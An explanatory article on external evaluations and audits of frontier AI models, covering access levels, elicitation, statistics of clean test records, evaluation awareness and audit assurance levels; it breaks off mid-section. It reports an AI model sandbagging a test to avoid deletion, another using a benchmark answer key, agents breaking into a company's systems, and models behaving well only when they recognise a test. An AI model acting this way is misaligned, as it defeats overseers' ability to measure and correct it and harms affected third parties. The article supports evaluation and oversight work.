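# External evaluations and audits of AI models before release: what they can establish and what they need to work

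## What external evaluations and audits are

An external evaluation of an AI model is a test by people who do not work for the company that trained the model and decides whether to release it. An audit is broader. Independent examiners use non-public information to check the company's claims about safety and security, and the practices behind those claims, against stated criteria. Both have developed around frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models, and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

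People in the field use the terms "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal with more than 40 authors, defines them separately, along with two related terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that run them. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. Assessment covers either or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records and technology, and verifies its claims, so that other people can rely on the conclusion.

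By that standard, most outside work to date has been evaluation. Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. But they define four assurance levels, or grades of confidence in an audit's findings, and they counted a review of one Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest level.

### What outsiders examine

Most evaluations measure what a model can do. Evaluators give it questions or tasks, score the results and compare the scores with those of human experts or other models. In November 2024 the American and British government institutes for AI safety published a joint test of Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the model completed 90% of the cybersecurity tasks at non-expert level and 36% of those at apprentice level. It did worse than human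 experts on biological research questions, though it beat them in some instances once testers gave it bioinformatics tools.

A capable model may still behave well, so evaluators also test how a model tends to act, such as whether it lies or does things nobody asked it to do. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, several outside organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that this access let the organisations identify cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) or scheming that might not show up elsewhere.

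Safeguards, which include a model's training to refuse dangerous requests and the filters that a developer places around the model, need separate tests. In the joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the institutes tried jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and some worked. Refusals can also hide a capability, because a tester who is refused an explanation of a dangerous procedure does not learn whether the model can give one. Someone else might later get the explanation with a jailbreak. Capability testers therefore often ask for a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals. OpenAI gave testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of GPT-5 with and without its mitigations.

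Auditing the organisation is the least common of these activities. The auditor examines the company's reasoning, records and controls, and a test of the model is one piece of evidence among several. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk that could come from its models automating research and development. METR published its original review with an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, usually with software tools.

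Some work falls between a test and an audit. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious actor could retrain the model into a dangerous tool for biology or hacking. Few outsiders have the infrastructure for such experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to criticise the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, calls this kind of review confirmatory, in contrast to a robustness assessment, in which outsiders apply their own methods. A confirmatory review costs less, but the developer chooses the question that the outsiders start from.

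### The life of a model and the usual point of entry

A developer trains a model over weeks or months, saving versions called checkpoints during the process. The model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. Later training shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Staff may then use the model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments. This internal deployment often starts well before customers have access. At release, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document that reports tests and safeguards. After release, the developer issues new versions and adds new tools, such as web search, and new ways for customers to adapt the model.

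The evaluation organisation Apollo Research notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently external tests often took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. OpenAI, however, reported in its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

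When evaluators start work only shortly before release, internal deployment goes largely unexamined. Apollo Research describes how a model deployed internally, with aims its developer never intended, might start running without authorisation on the company's own systems or tamper with the training of its successor. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argued that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was moving towards work inside developers when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Its point about timing still holds, because a test just before release comes too late to prevent harm that happens during training.

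Models get less outside scrutiny after release. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments were one-off snapshots and that companies frequently updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has outlined an alternative in which models are tested at intervals throughout their life cycle. Testing would be repeated when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, when a developer adds a significant feature, or when third-party research makes it possible to elicit new abilities from an existing model.

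### Three kinds of access

What evaluators can find also depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as reasoning traces or the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. With white-box access, evaluators can also inspect and modify the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and observe its internal activity as it runs. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had only black-box access at the end of 2025. A few collaborations with government institutes had included access to reasoning traces and internal documents.

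One reason to give evaluators deeper access is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) notes that a model which can both deceive and recognise a test could look harmless during the evaluation and act differently in use. An evaluator who reads only outputs would see the same good behaviour from that model as from a safe one. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internals as well, though the evaluator may not understand them.

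The three labels leave out two other things that evaluators need. The first is the right version of the model. A tester with only black-box access to a helpful-only model can learn more about dangerous capabilities than one who reads the reasoning traces of the public version. The second is information about the company. Auditors need governance records and interviews with employees to find out who approved a release or whether staff read the alerts from a monitoring system, because they can't learn this from the model's weights.

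### Why anyone wants outsiders

Developers test their own models extensively and still do much of the evaluation work, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026. The first objection to leaving this work to them is that the company judging whether a model is safe enough to release has a conflict of interest, because it also competes on speed and earns money from the release. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on internal safety teams, which may have to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. This pressure can matter even at an honest company. Close-knit teams also talk themselves out of doubts, and an outsider has less reason to go along with them.

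Some safety evidence is unfit for publication. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. An independent outsider can instead study the confidential material and, as Apollo Research describes it, report only the conclusion. The public then has to trust the outsider, which is why so much of the debate in this field is about who the outsiders are and who pays them.

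The remaining reason to use outside evaluators is their expertise. A software company may have few people who know how a virologist works or how an attacker moves through a network. Outsiders who work with several developers can also compare them and apply what they learn from one to the next. Apollo concedes that developers have far more context for investigating their own training runs than a third party could feasibly acquire. But it argues that detecting a scheming model takes different skills from building one, and that a specialist group can spread the cost of those skills over many clients.

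Audits could also help careful developers compete. A careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on precautions, and a hospital or bank buying a model cannot easily tell them apart. A credible audit would let buyers see the difference. The benefit shrinks if only careful companies take part, since they bear a cost that their rivals avoid.

There is only thin evidence that outside scrutiny changes outcomes. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the British and American institutes uncovered safety problems, which developers fixed before release, and the gpt-oss review led OpenAI to change its procedure. These accounts come from developers and from authors, many of whom work for evaluation organisations, so both groups have reason to present the work as useful.

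### Who does the work

| Organisation | Kind | Work |
|---|---|---|
| METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) | Non-profit | Measures how long a task models can complete on their own; reviews developers' risk reports |
| Apollo Research | Has described itself as a non-profit | Tests whether models deceive people or evade human control |
| Transluce | Non-profit | Studies model behaviour and looks for gaps in developers' own tests |
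| SecureBio | Non-profit | Tests abilities in biology that could help someone make a weapon |
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | British government | Tests frontier models and their safeguards |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government | Tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers |
| Irregular | Company | Tests abilities in offensive cybersecurity |
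| Vals AI | Company | Runs benchmarks of professional work such as law and finance |
| AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) | Non-profit | Develops and promotes standards for audits |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Industry group of evaluators | Works on common standards for evaluations |

Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI describes itself as a think tank and does not intend to conduct audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI and is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions under which they disclose how they worked and any conflicts of interest.

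Audits involve both public and private bodies partly because government capacity is limited. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to audit every frontier developer, or keep up with the technology. They propose that private auditors conduct the audits while public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligence, roughly as in financial auditing.

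### From GPT-4 to the pledges of 2026

OpenAI dates its support for independent evaluations of early checkpoints to the launch of GPT-4 in March 2023. Governments became involved that November, when Britain hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was coordinating outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. AVERI launched in January 2026 with a proposal for full audits, and a month later METR began a pilot assessment of risks inside four developers. The Hugging Face break-in that summer increased the pressure for outside scrutiny. In September Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match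 it (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). At the end of that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

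## What a test result can and cannot prove

A test that finds a problem is stronger evidence than one that finds nothing. Breaking into a practice network proves that a model can do it, while failing shows only that the model didn't succeed with the tools, instructions and number of attempts it was given. These failed attempts cause most of the problems in practice, because developers cite them as evidence that a model is safe to release.

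### Finding a capability and failing to find one

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a successful test as a lower bound on what the model can do. To establish that bound, the evaluator must rule out a lucky guess or an answer the model memorised in training. The bound also applies only to the task as set. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but it may do much better or worse on real networks.

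A failed test does not set an upper limit on what a model can do. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking skills, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first score was low because of the scaffold, so it did not show that GPT-4 Turbo was bad at this task.

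Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the full extent of what it can do, through methods such as better prompts, better tools, more computing time per answer and sometimes extra training. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. To be usable, a result must therefore be reported with the model version, the tools the model had, the number of attempts and how much effort the evaluators put into improving its performance.

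### What a claim of inability needs

Developers often want to claim more than that testing did not find a dangerous capability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes an inability argument, which holds that a system could not perform a given task even if nobody tried to prevent it. This can form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Evaluators work out which capabilities a harmful outcome would require and how those capabilities depend on one another. They then write and run tests for each capability and turn the scores into a probability that the model can do the task.

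Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators testing for misuse must be better at drawing out dangerous capabilities than the people who might later abuse the model. Evaluators can gain this advantage by using a helpful-only model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples of the dangerous task. They lose the advantage if someone steals the weights, since the thief can do the same. A claim that a model can't do a dangerous task therefore depends on the developer's security as well as on the test, and it's easier to support when the potential attackers are amateurs than when they include a state with a large budget.

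Fine-tuning also helps against a model that holds back on purpose. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. It argues that a scheming model could not get round fine-tuning without a sudden jump in capability, but acknowledges that fine-tuning may still miss latent abilities. Fine-tuning also requires examples of success, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that none exist for types of attack that humans have not yet invented.

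Evaluators can measure how reliably their procedure elicits a capability. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends a positive control, in which the evaluator runs the same procedure on a reference model known to have the capability and counts how often the procedure brings it out. Suppose the procedure succeeds in 90% of runs on dangerous models and gives a false alarm in 10% of runs on safe ones. A single run that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth. If false alarms occurred in 85% of runs on safe models, the same result would cut the odds by only a third. Kaur, who works at the research arm of the security company APIsec, chose these figures as illustrations, but the same calculation works for any pair of rates. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish the detection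 rate.

Even with good elicitation, a test shows only what a model can do with the prompts and tools available at the time. People keep finding better ones after release, and developers often can't recall a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, therefore asks testers to estimate what a motivated bad actor could reach with a comparable amount of later improvement. The paper acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and that there is no clear point at which testers have done enough. Developers can leave a margin by treating a model as dangerous well before its scores reach the level that worries them, but the size of that margin is a judgement. A new scaffold alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score fourteenfold, and the margin would have had to cover that rise.

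Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds on capability. They are right about a model's maximum ability. This limit matters most for systems that act on their own, because a misaligned system might use abilities that its human testers never found. But evaluators can give evidence for the narrower claim that an attacker with a stated budget, time and level of skill would get no further than the evaluators did.

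### How much a clean record is worth

Other tests measure how often a model fails, for example by giving a harmful answer or taking an unauthorised action. Suppose an evaluator runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this rule when reading reports of operations with no complications.

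If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. A model with a higher rate would get through all 1,000 trials without failing less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower or even zero, but a model that people use ten million times a day could fail up to 30,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, and shows that the result depends on whether only harmful answers count as failures or missing refusals and gibberish do too.

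Getting through many test prompts without a failure is good evidence that a model does not fail often. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without a failure. AdvBench, a public benchmark with 520 harmful requests, is large enough to detect such a model, but a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would get through it without a failure 59% of the time. This kind of testing is impractical for rare catastrophes. To show with 95% confidence that a model used ten million times a day would cause on average no more than one disaster a year, an evaluator would need about 11 billion trials without a disaster.

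All these figures rest on four assumptions:

- The trials are independent of one another.
- They come from the same mixture of situations as real use.
- The scoring catches every failure.
- The evaluator fixed the number of trials in advance.

Test prompts are often not independent because test writers produce many of them from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If 1,000 prompts come in families of 25, and answers within a family have a modest correlation of 0.1, the prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. The upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%, although Kaur warns that the correction is only an approximation.

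Published results don't always make clear what counted as a trial. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model counted four harmful cases among 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate a failure rate per prompt but not per response, although responses are what users receive. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with Anthropic's use of Pass@30, which counts a task as solved if at least one of 30 attempts succeeds. The paper adds that a reported 0% with no denominator does not establish that there were zero events, since the developer may have rounded the figure.

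Evaluators also rarely fix the number of trials in advance. They check results as they arrive and stop when these seem good enough, and each check is another opportunity for the results to look reassuring by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next session will reveal a kind of failure testers have not yet seen. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it. It covers only new kinds of failure, on the reasoning that developers can fix or plan for the kinds they know. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they find will belong to a new species.

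The method works like a series of imaginary bets. For each possible value of the remaining risk, a gambler bets that the true risk is lower. The gambler's money grows a little after every session without a new kind of failure and shrinks when one appears. If the true risk were at least that high, the gambler would seldom become rich, so a large fortune rules that value out. Testing can stop once the method has ruled out every value above the developer's chosen limit. On a set of real coding sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than simpler statistical approaches. It still needs test sessions that match real use or differ from it in a known way, and a reliable way to tell a new kind of failure from one already seen.

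When a model fails every test of a dangerous task with many steps, how much this proves also depends on whether an agent could keep its progress between attempts in real use. Phuong and colleagues (2024) divided such tasks into milestones and started two Gemini 1.0 models ten times at each milestone. On a task with four milestones, both models failed all 40 unaided attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses this record to calculate how many attempts an agent could make in real use before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof, if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

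The gap arises because extra attempts help far more when an agent keeps its progress after a failure. If the chance p of passing each milestone is small, the chance of passing all four in B attempts is about Bp⁴ when failures erase progress and (Bp)⁴/24 when they don't. Both results also assume that an agent that reaches a milestone by itself is no more likely to pass it than one the testers placed there. The milestone tests cannot check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues mention earlier work in which milestone methods underestimated how often models completed whole tasks.

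### When the test does not resemble real use

Statistics can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing or takes place in the wrong setting. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research skills. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had inferred from the unusual form of the questions which benchmark they came from, then found the answer key and used it. A correct answer obtained that way is evidence of considerable skill, but it doesn't show that the model could have done the research.

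Ecological validity is the degree to which the test setting resembles the setting of use. Kaur compared the wording of two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a common measure of text similarity, benchmark prompts scored 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. Real use also includes attacks, which the benchmarks may resemble more closely, but Kaur could not check this because there is no public collection of real attacks. Regardless of these scores, if failures occur in situations that the test almost never includes, finding no failures in the test puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use. The evaluator has to add an assumption that links the two settings and defend it separately.

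Evaluation awareness can make a model's failure rate lower in testing than in real use, even when the test prompts resemble real ones. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of them, but fails at some rate q whenever it takes the situation to be real. It can then fail in only the remaining tenth of trials, so its failure rate in testing is 0.1q. The 1,000 trials without a failure still limit that rate to 0.3%, but q could be as high as 3%, or 300,000 failures a day at ten million daily uses. This calculation assumes that the model recognises each test independently, that its chance of doing so doesn't depend on how tempting the situation is, and that it never mistakes real use for a test.

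| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on failures in use after 1,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed for a bound of 0.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 2,000 |
| 90% | 3% | 10,000 |
| 99% | 30% | 100,000 |
| 100% | None | No number is enough |

The evaluator would also need to know the share in the left-hand column, which is hard to measure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. These figures can't be used directly in the table, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or may notice and behave the same. In the same study, explicit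 reasoning about being tested appeared in only 1.2–26.8% of samples from alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

A model that doesn't mention being tested may still be aware of it. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites tests by UK AISI in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in 2.3% of interactions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues for this reason that safety claims should specify which form of awareness the evaluators measured.

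A model's suspicion that it is being tested does less harm to the result if real use would trigger the same suspicion. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A strange request may make a model suspect a test in both settings, so its behaviour in the test can still represent its behaviour in real use. An artificial file system or a fake company exists only in the test, so the suspicion it causes would not arise in real use.

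Williams and colleagues tried to remove such clues by using real conversations between users and an earlier model. They kept everything up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted the misbehaviour. Across several GPT-5 releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of 92% of large changes in misbehaviour, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. In its worst forecast, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 in use. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulated and real software environments.

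Outsiders without access to private conversations can use public ones, but this raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. With either source, a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss the rarest failures, such as a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations.

### Tests of capability and tests of tendencies

A capability test tries to find the most a model can do. If a model solves a task, it has the ability, whether or not it knows it is being tested. That awareness distorts the result only if the model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model took a chemistry test containing a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. Evaluators can partly guard against sandbagging,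 for example by fine-tuning the model on the task or reading its reasoning. A model that hid an ability from everyone, including attackers, would pose less risk of misuse. The greater concern is a model that hides an ability from testers and later reveals it to a customer.

A propensity test measures what a model will choose to do when it believes the situation is real, so the model's belief about its situation is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. There is no maximum performance to elicit, and fine-tuning doesn't help, because training a model to deceive people would change the tendency being studied. Good behaviour therefore proves little if the model may have noticed the test. Misbehaviour still proves that the model will act this way in at least one setting, though not how often it would do so elsewhere.

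Vishwarupe and colleagues show how a reassuring test result can support a false claim. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in use is below 10%. If being tested suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. More runs of the same test would only make the 5% estimate more precise. Pooling the runs with samples from real use doesn't help if the evaluator reports a single average. A model that always behaves well in tests and never in use gets the same average, 50%, as a model that behaves well half the time in both. The evaluator has to compare the two settings directly, or change how aware the model is of being tested and measure how its behavior changes, as auditors have done in experiments with deeper access.

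### When a limited result is enough

Arguably, a test only has to improve a decision, not prove that a model is safe. Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR that evaluations inform a cycle of testing and fixing before a developer decides on release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said in the same report that evaluators can often learn little from results about other settings. But he saw fairly strong evidence that current models that game their tasks aren't pursuing long-term goals.

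The reply is clearly right about positive findings. When evaluators show that a model can find and exploit software flaws, the developer can restrict access or add safeguards without knowing how far that ability extends. A developer can also assume that a dangerous capability is present and protect against it, even if tests haven't found it. The release decision then depends on the safeguards rather than on the negative test result.

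A clean record can justify a release when each failure does little harm and someone will notice and correct it. Suppose a company gives 1,000 coding requests a day to a model whose failure rate has an upper bound of 0.3%, and engineers review every change. They should expect at most about three failures a day, which they can probably handle. The same bound would not justify releasing a model whose failures could each kill many people. Kaur derives the number of clean trials needed from how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a wrong release would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and initially considers a dangerous failure rate and a rate half as high equally likely. The regulator needs 915 clean trials if the dangerous rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

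These numbers are again reliable only if the tests resemble actual use. If a model might be behaving well because it has recognised the test, the release decision needs a different kind of evidence, such as evidence that the model's access is limited or findings from examining its internals. For this reason, outside evaluators have sometimes declined to give a verdict.

Evaluators also have to state the limits of a limited result in a form that someone can check. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state their assumptions explicitly and expire automatically when a key one stops being true. An evaluator might report that a named version of a model failed to complete a certain kind of attack, given stated tools and three weeks of elicitation by specialists. That finding would expire if the developer added a new tool, someone published a better scaffold, or the weights leaked.

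## Levels of assurance and what each lets an auditor conclude

Two auditors may both conclude that a company's safeguards work as described, even if one read the company's documents for three weeks and the other spent a year comparing them with logs and interviewing staff. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state how much confidence its verdict deserves, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level is separate from the verdict, so an auditor could find, at a high level of assurance, that a developer's safeguards are very poor.

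### Limited and reasonable assurance in finance

Accountants already make a similar distinction. When they review a company's accounts, as they often do for quarterly figures, they give limited assurance. They mostly question managers and look for figures that don't fit together. They then report only that they have seen nothing to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong, meaning wrong in a way that could change the decision of someone who relies on them.

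A full audit of the annual accounts gives reasonable assurance, which is a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. The auditors test the company's controls and check samples of transactions against outside evidence, such as confirmations from banks. They then give a positive opinion that the accounts are fair in all material respects. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" between what financial auditors promise and the public belief that an audit rules out fraud. They want AI auditors to state their level of assurance clearly, partly to avoid the same misunderstanding.

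### The four levels

In the table below, each level adds to the access of the one before it. An API is the interface through which other software uses a model, and red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The costs are the authors' estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years for the lead auditor | Continuous |
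| Estimated cost | $300,000–600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Access to systems | Several versions of a model through an API, with reasoning traces and output probabilities; safety filters on or off | Samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use; removal of all safeguards | Weights and internals of all models; training data | Tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure |
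| Access to the company | Written statements; organisation chart; a few key staff | Safety cases; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | Any system, decision or relevant person; internal messages about safety and security | Inspections of sites and interviews at short notice |
| Main methods | Private tests; limited red-teaming; reading documents | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Continuous monitoring; review of major decisions as the company makes them | Checks on hardware; several independent teams; attacks on the monitoring tools |
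| Example conclusion | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | The company's test results held up when repeated, and it followed its own release rules | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous fine-tuning, even allowing for attempts at evasion |
| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents; basic failures of safeguards | Negligence; cherry-picked results; practice that departs from policy | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
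| Cannot detect | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; tampered chips | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

Suppose a developer says it tests every model for hacking skills before employees start to use it. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, asks managers whether staff follow it and runs separate tests on one model, but takes the managers' answers largely on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor compares the test logs for several models with the dates when employees got access, repeats some of the tests and asks engineers how they made the decisions in practice. This would probably expose a skipped test on one of those models, but not a model the developer never mentioned. At AAL-3, the auditor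 also has detailed records of the developer's computing use and can look for a large training run that matches no known model. At AAL-4, the hardware produces those records in a form the developer can't alter without being noticed.

Audits at the two lower levels mainly find mistakes. A company that set out to deceive its auditors would have a fair chance of succeeding at either level. AAL-3 makes deception much harder, but Brundage and colleagues concede that it wouldn't satisfy a sceptic who expects the company to exploit every opening. They designed AAL-4 for that sceptic. Because the auditing literature has no settled meaning for "very high assurance", they took the idea from how arms control treaties are verified. As an example, they suggest using AAL-4 for an agreement between the United States and China on basic safety standards, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

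The scheme's levels correspond only loosely to the terms used in financial auditing. AAL-1 uses the name "limited assurance", and its example conclusion is worded in the negative, like that of an accountant's review. The authors acknowledge that some standards in other fields wouldn't count so short an engagement as an audit. AAL-2 relies on samples and direct evidence, as an ordinary financial audit does. But financial auditors must plan their work to catch material fraud as well as error, and the scheme calls for little such planning below AAL-3.

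Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. One possible definition of a leader is a company that, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They also borrow a rule from financial auditing that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it.

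### Correct findings that mislead

An auditor can be right about everything they examined and still give readers a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating part of the company as enough to judge the whole, and they describe four forms of it.

Portfolio blindness occurs when auditors examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. A developer runs many systems, including research models, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might correctly find that the public chatbot refuses to help with hacking, even though employees use a more capable version that doesn't refuse. The Hugging Face break-in is a real example because, according to Apollo Research, tests of the final checkpoint would have missed it.

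Configuration drift can make a finding obsolete even if the model's weights stay the same, because the model's behaviour also depends on its standing instructions, filters, memory and tools. Suppose an auditor tests a model that has no access to the internet, and a month later the developer adds web search or relaxes a filter for some users. The audit no longer describes the current product. The same mismatch can occur on the day of the audit if the developer supplies a test version that differs from the one customers use. AAL-2 auditors can compare statistical patterns in the outputs to confirm that the two models match, but there is little research on whether outsiders could reliably detect a change in the instructions or filters.

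A system can also be unsafe even if each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse a request to attack a network, yet carry out each step of the attack when a program sends it the steps one at a time as ordinary technical tasks. An auditor who tests only the chatbot would miss this. An auditor who tests a model without its controls can also overestimate the risk, because a model with alarming abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls.

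The fourth form concerns security. A company may protect its public service with identity checks, limits on use and monitoring for abuse, but store the model's weights on a poorly defended server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without those protections. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had secrets about their AI research stolen, and think many more cases remain unknown.

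To avoid abstraction errors, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. If a company can't account for its use of computing power, it may have models that the auditor doesn't know about, or it may not fully understand its own activities. Evidence about governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust everything else. For example, a safety document deserves less trust if its author was under pressure to finish before a launch. Brundage and colleagues insist that abstraction errors aren't rare, but they support this with examples rather than a count.

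### Why conclusions expire

Even a conclusion about the whole company gets out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to define in advance what counts as a material change, such as a change to the model version, the safety settings or how customers access the model, so that findings expire when their assumptions fail. If one occurs, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone has reviewed it. A simpler alternative is a fixed expiry date.

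How often auditors should check something depends mainly on how fast it changes:

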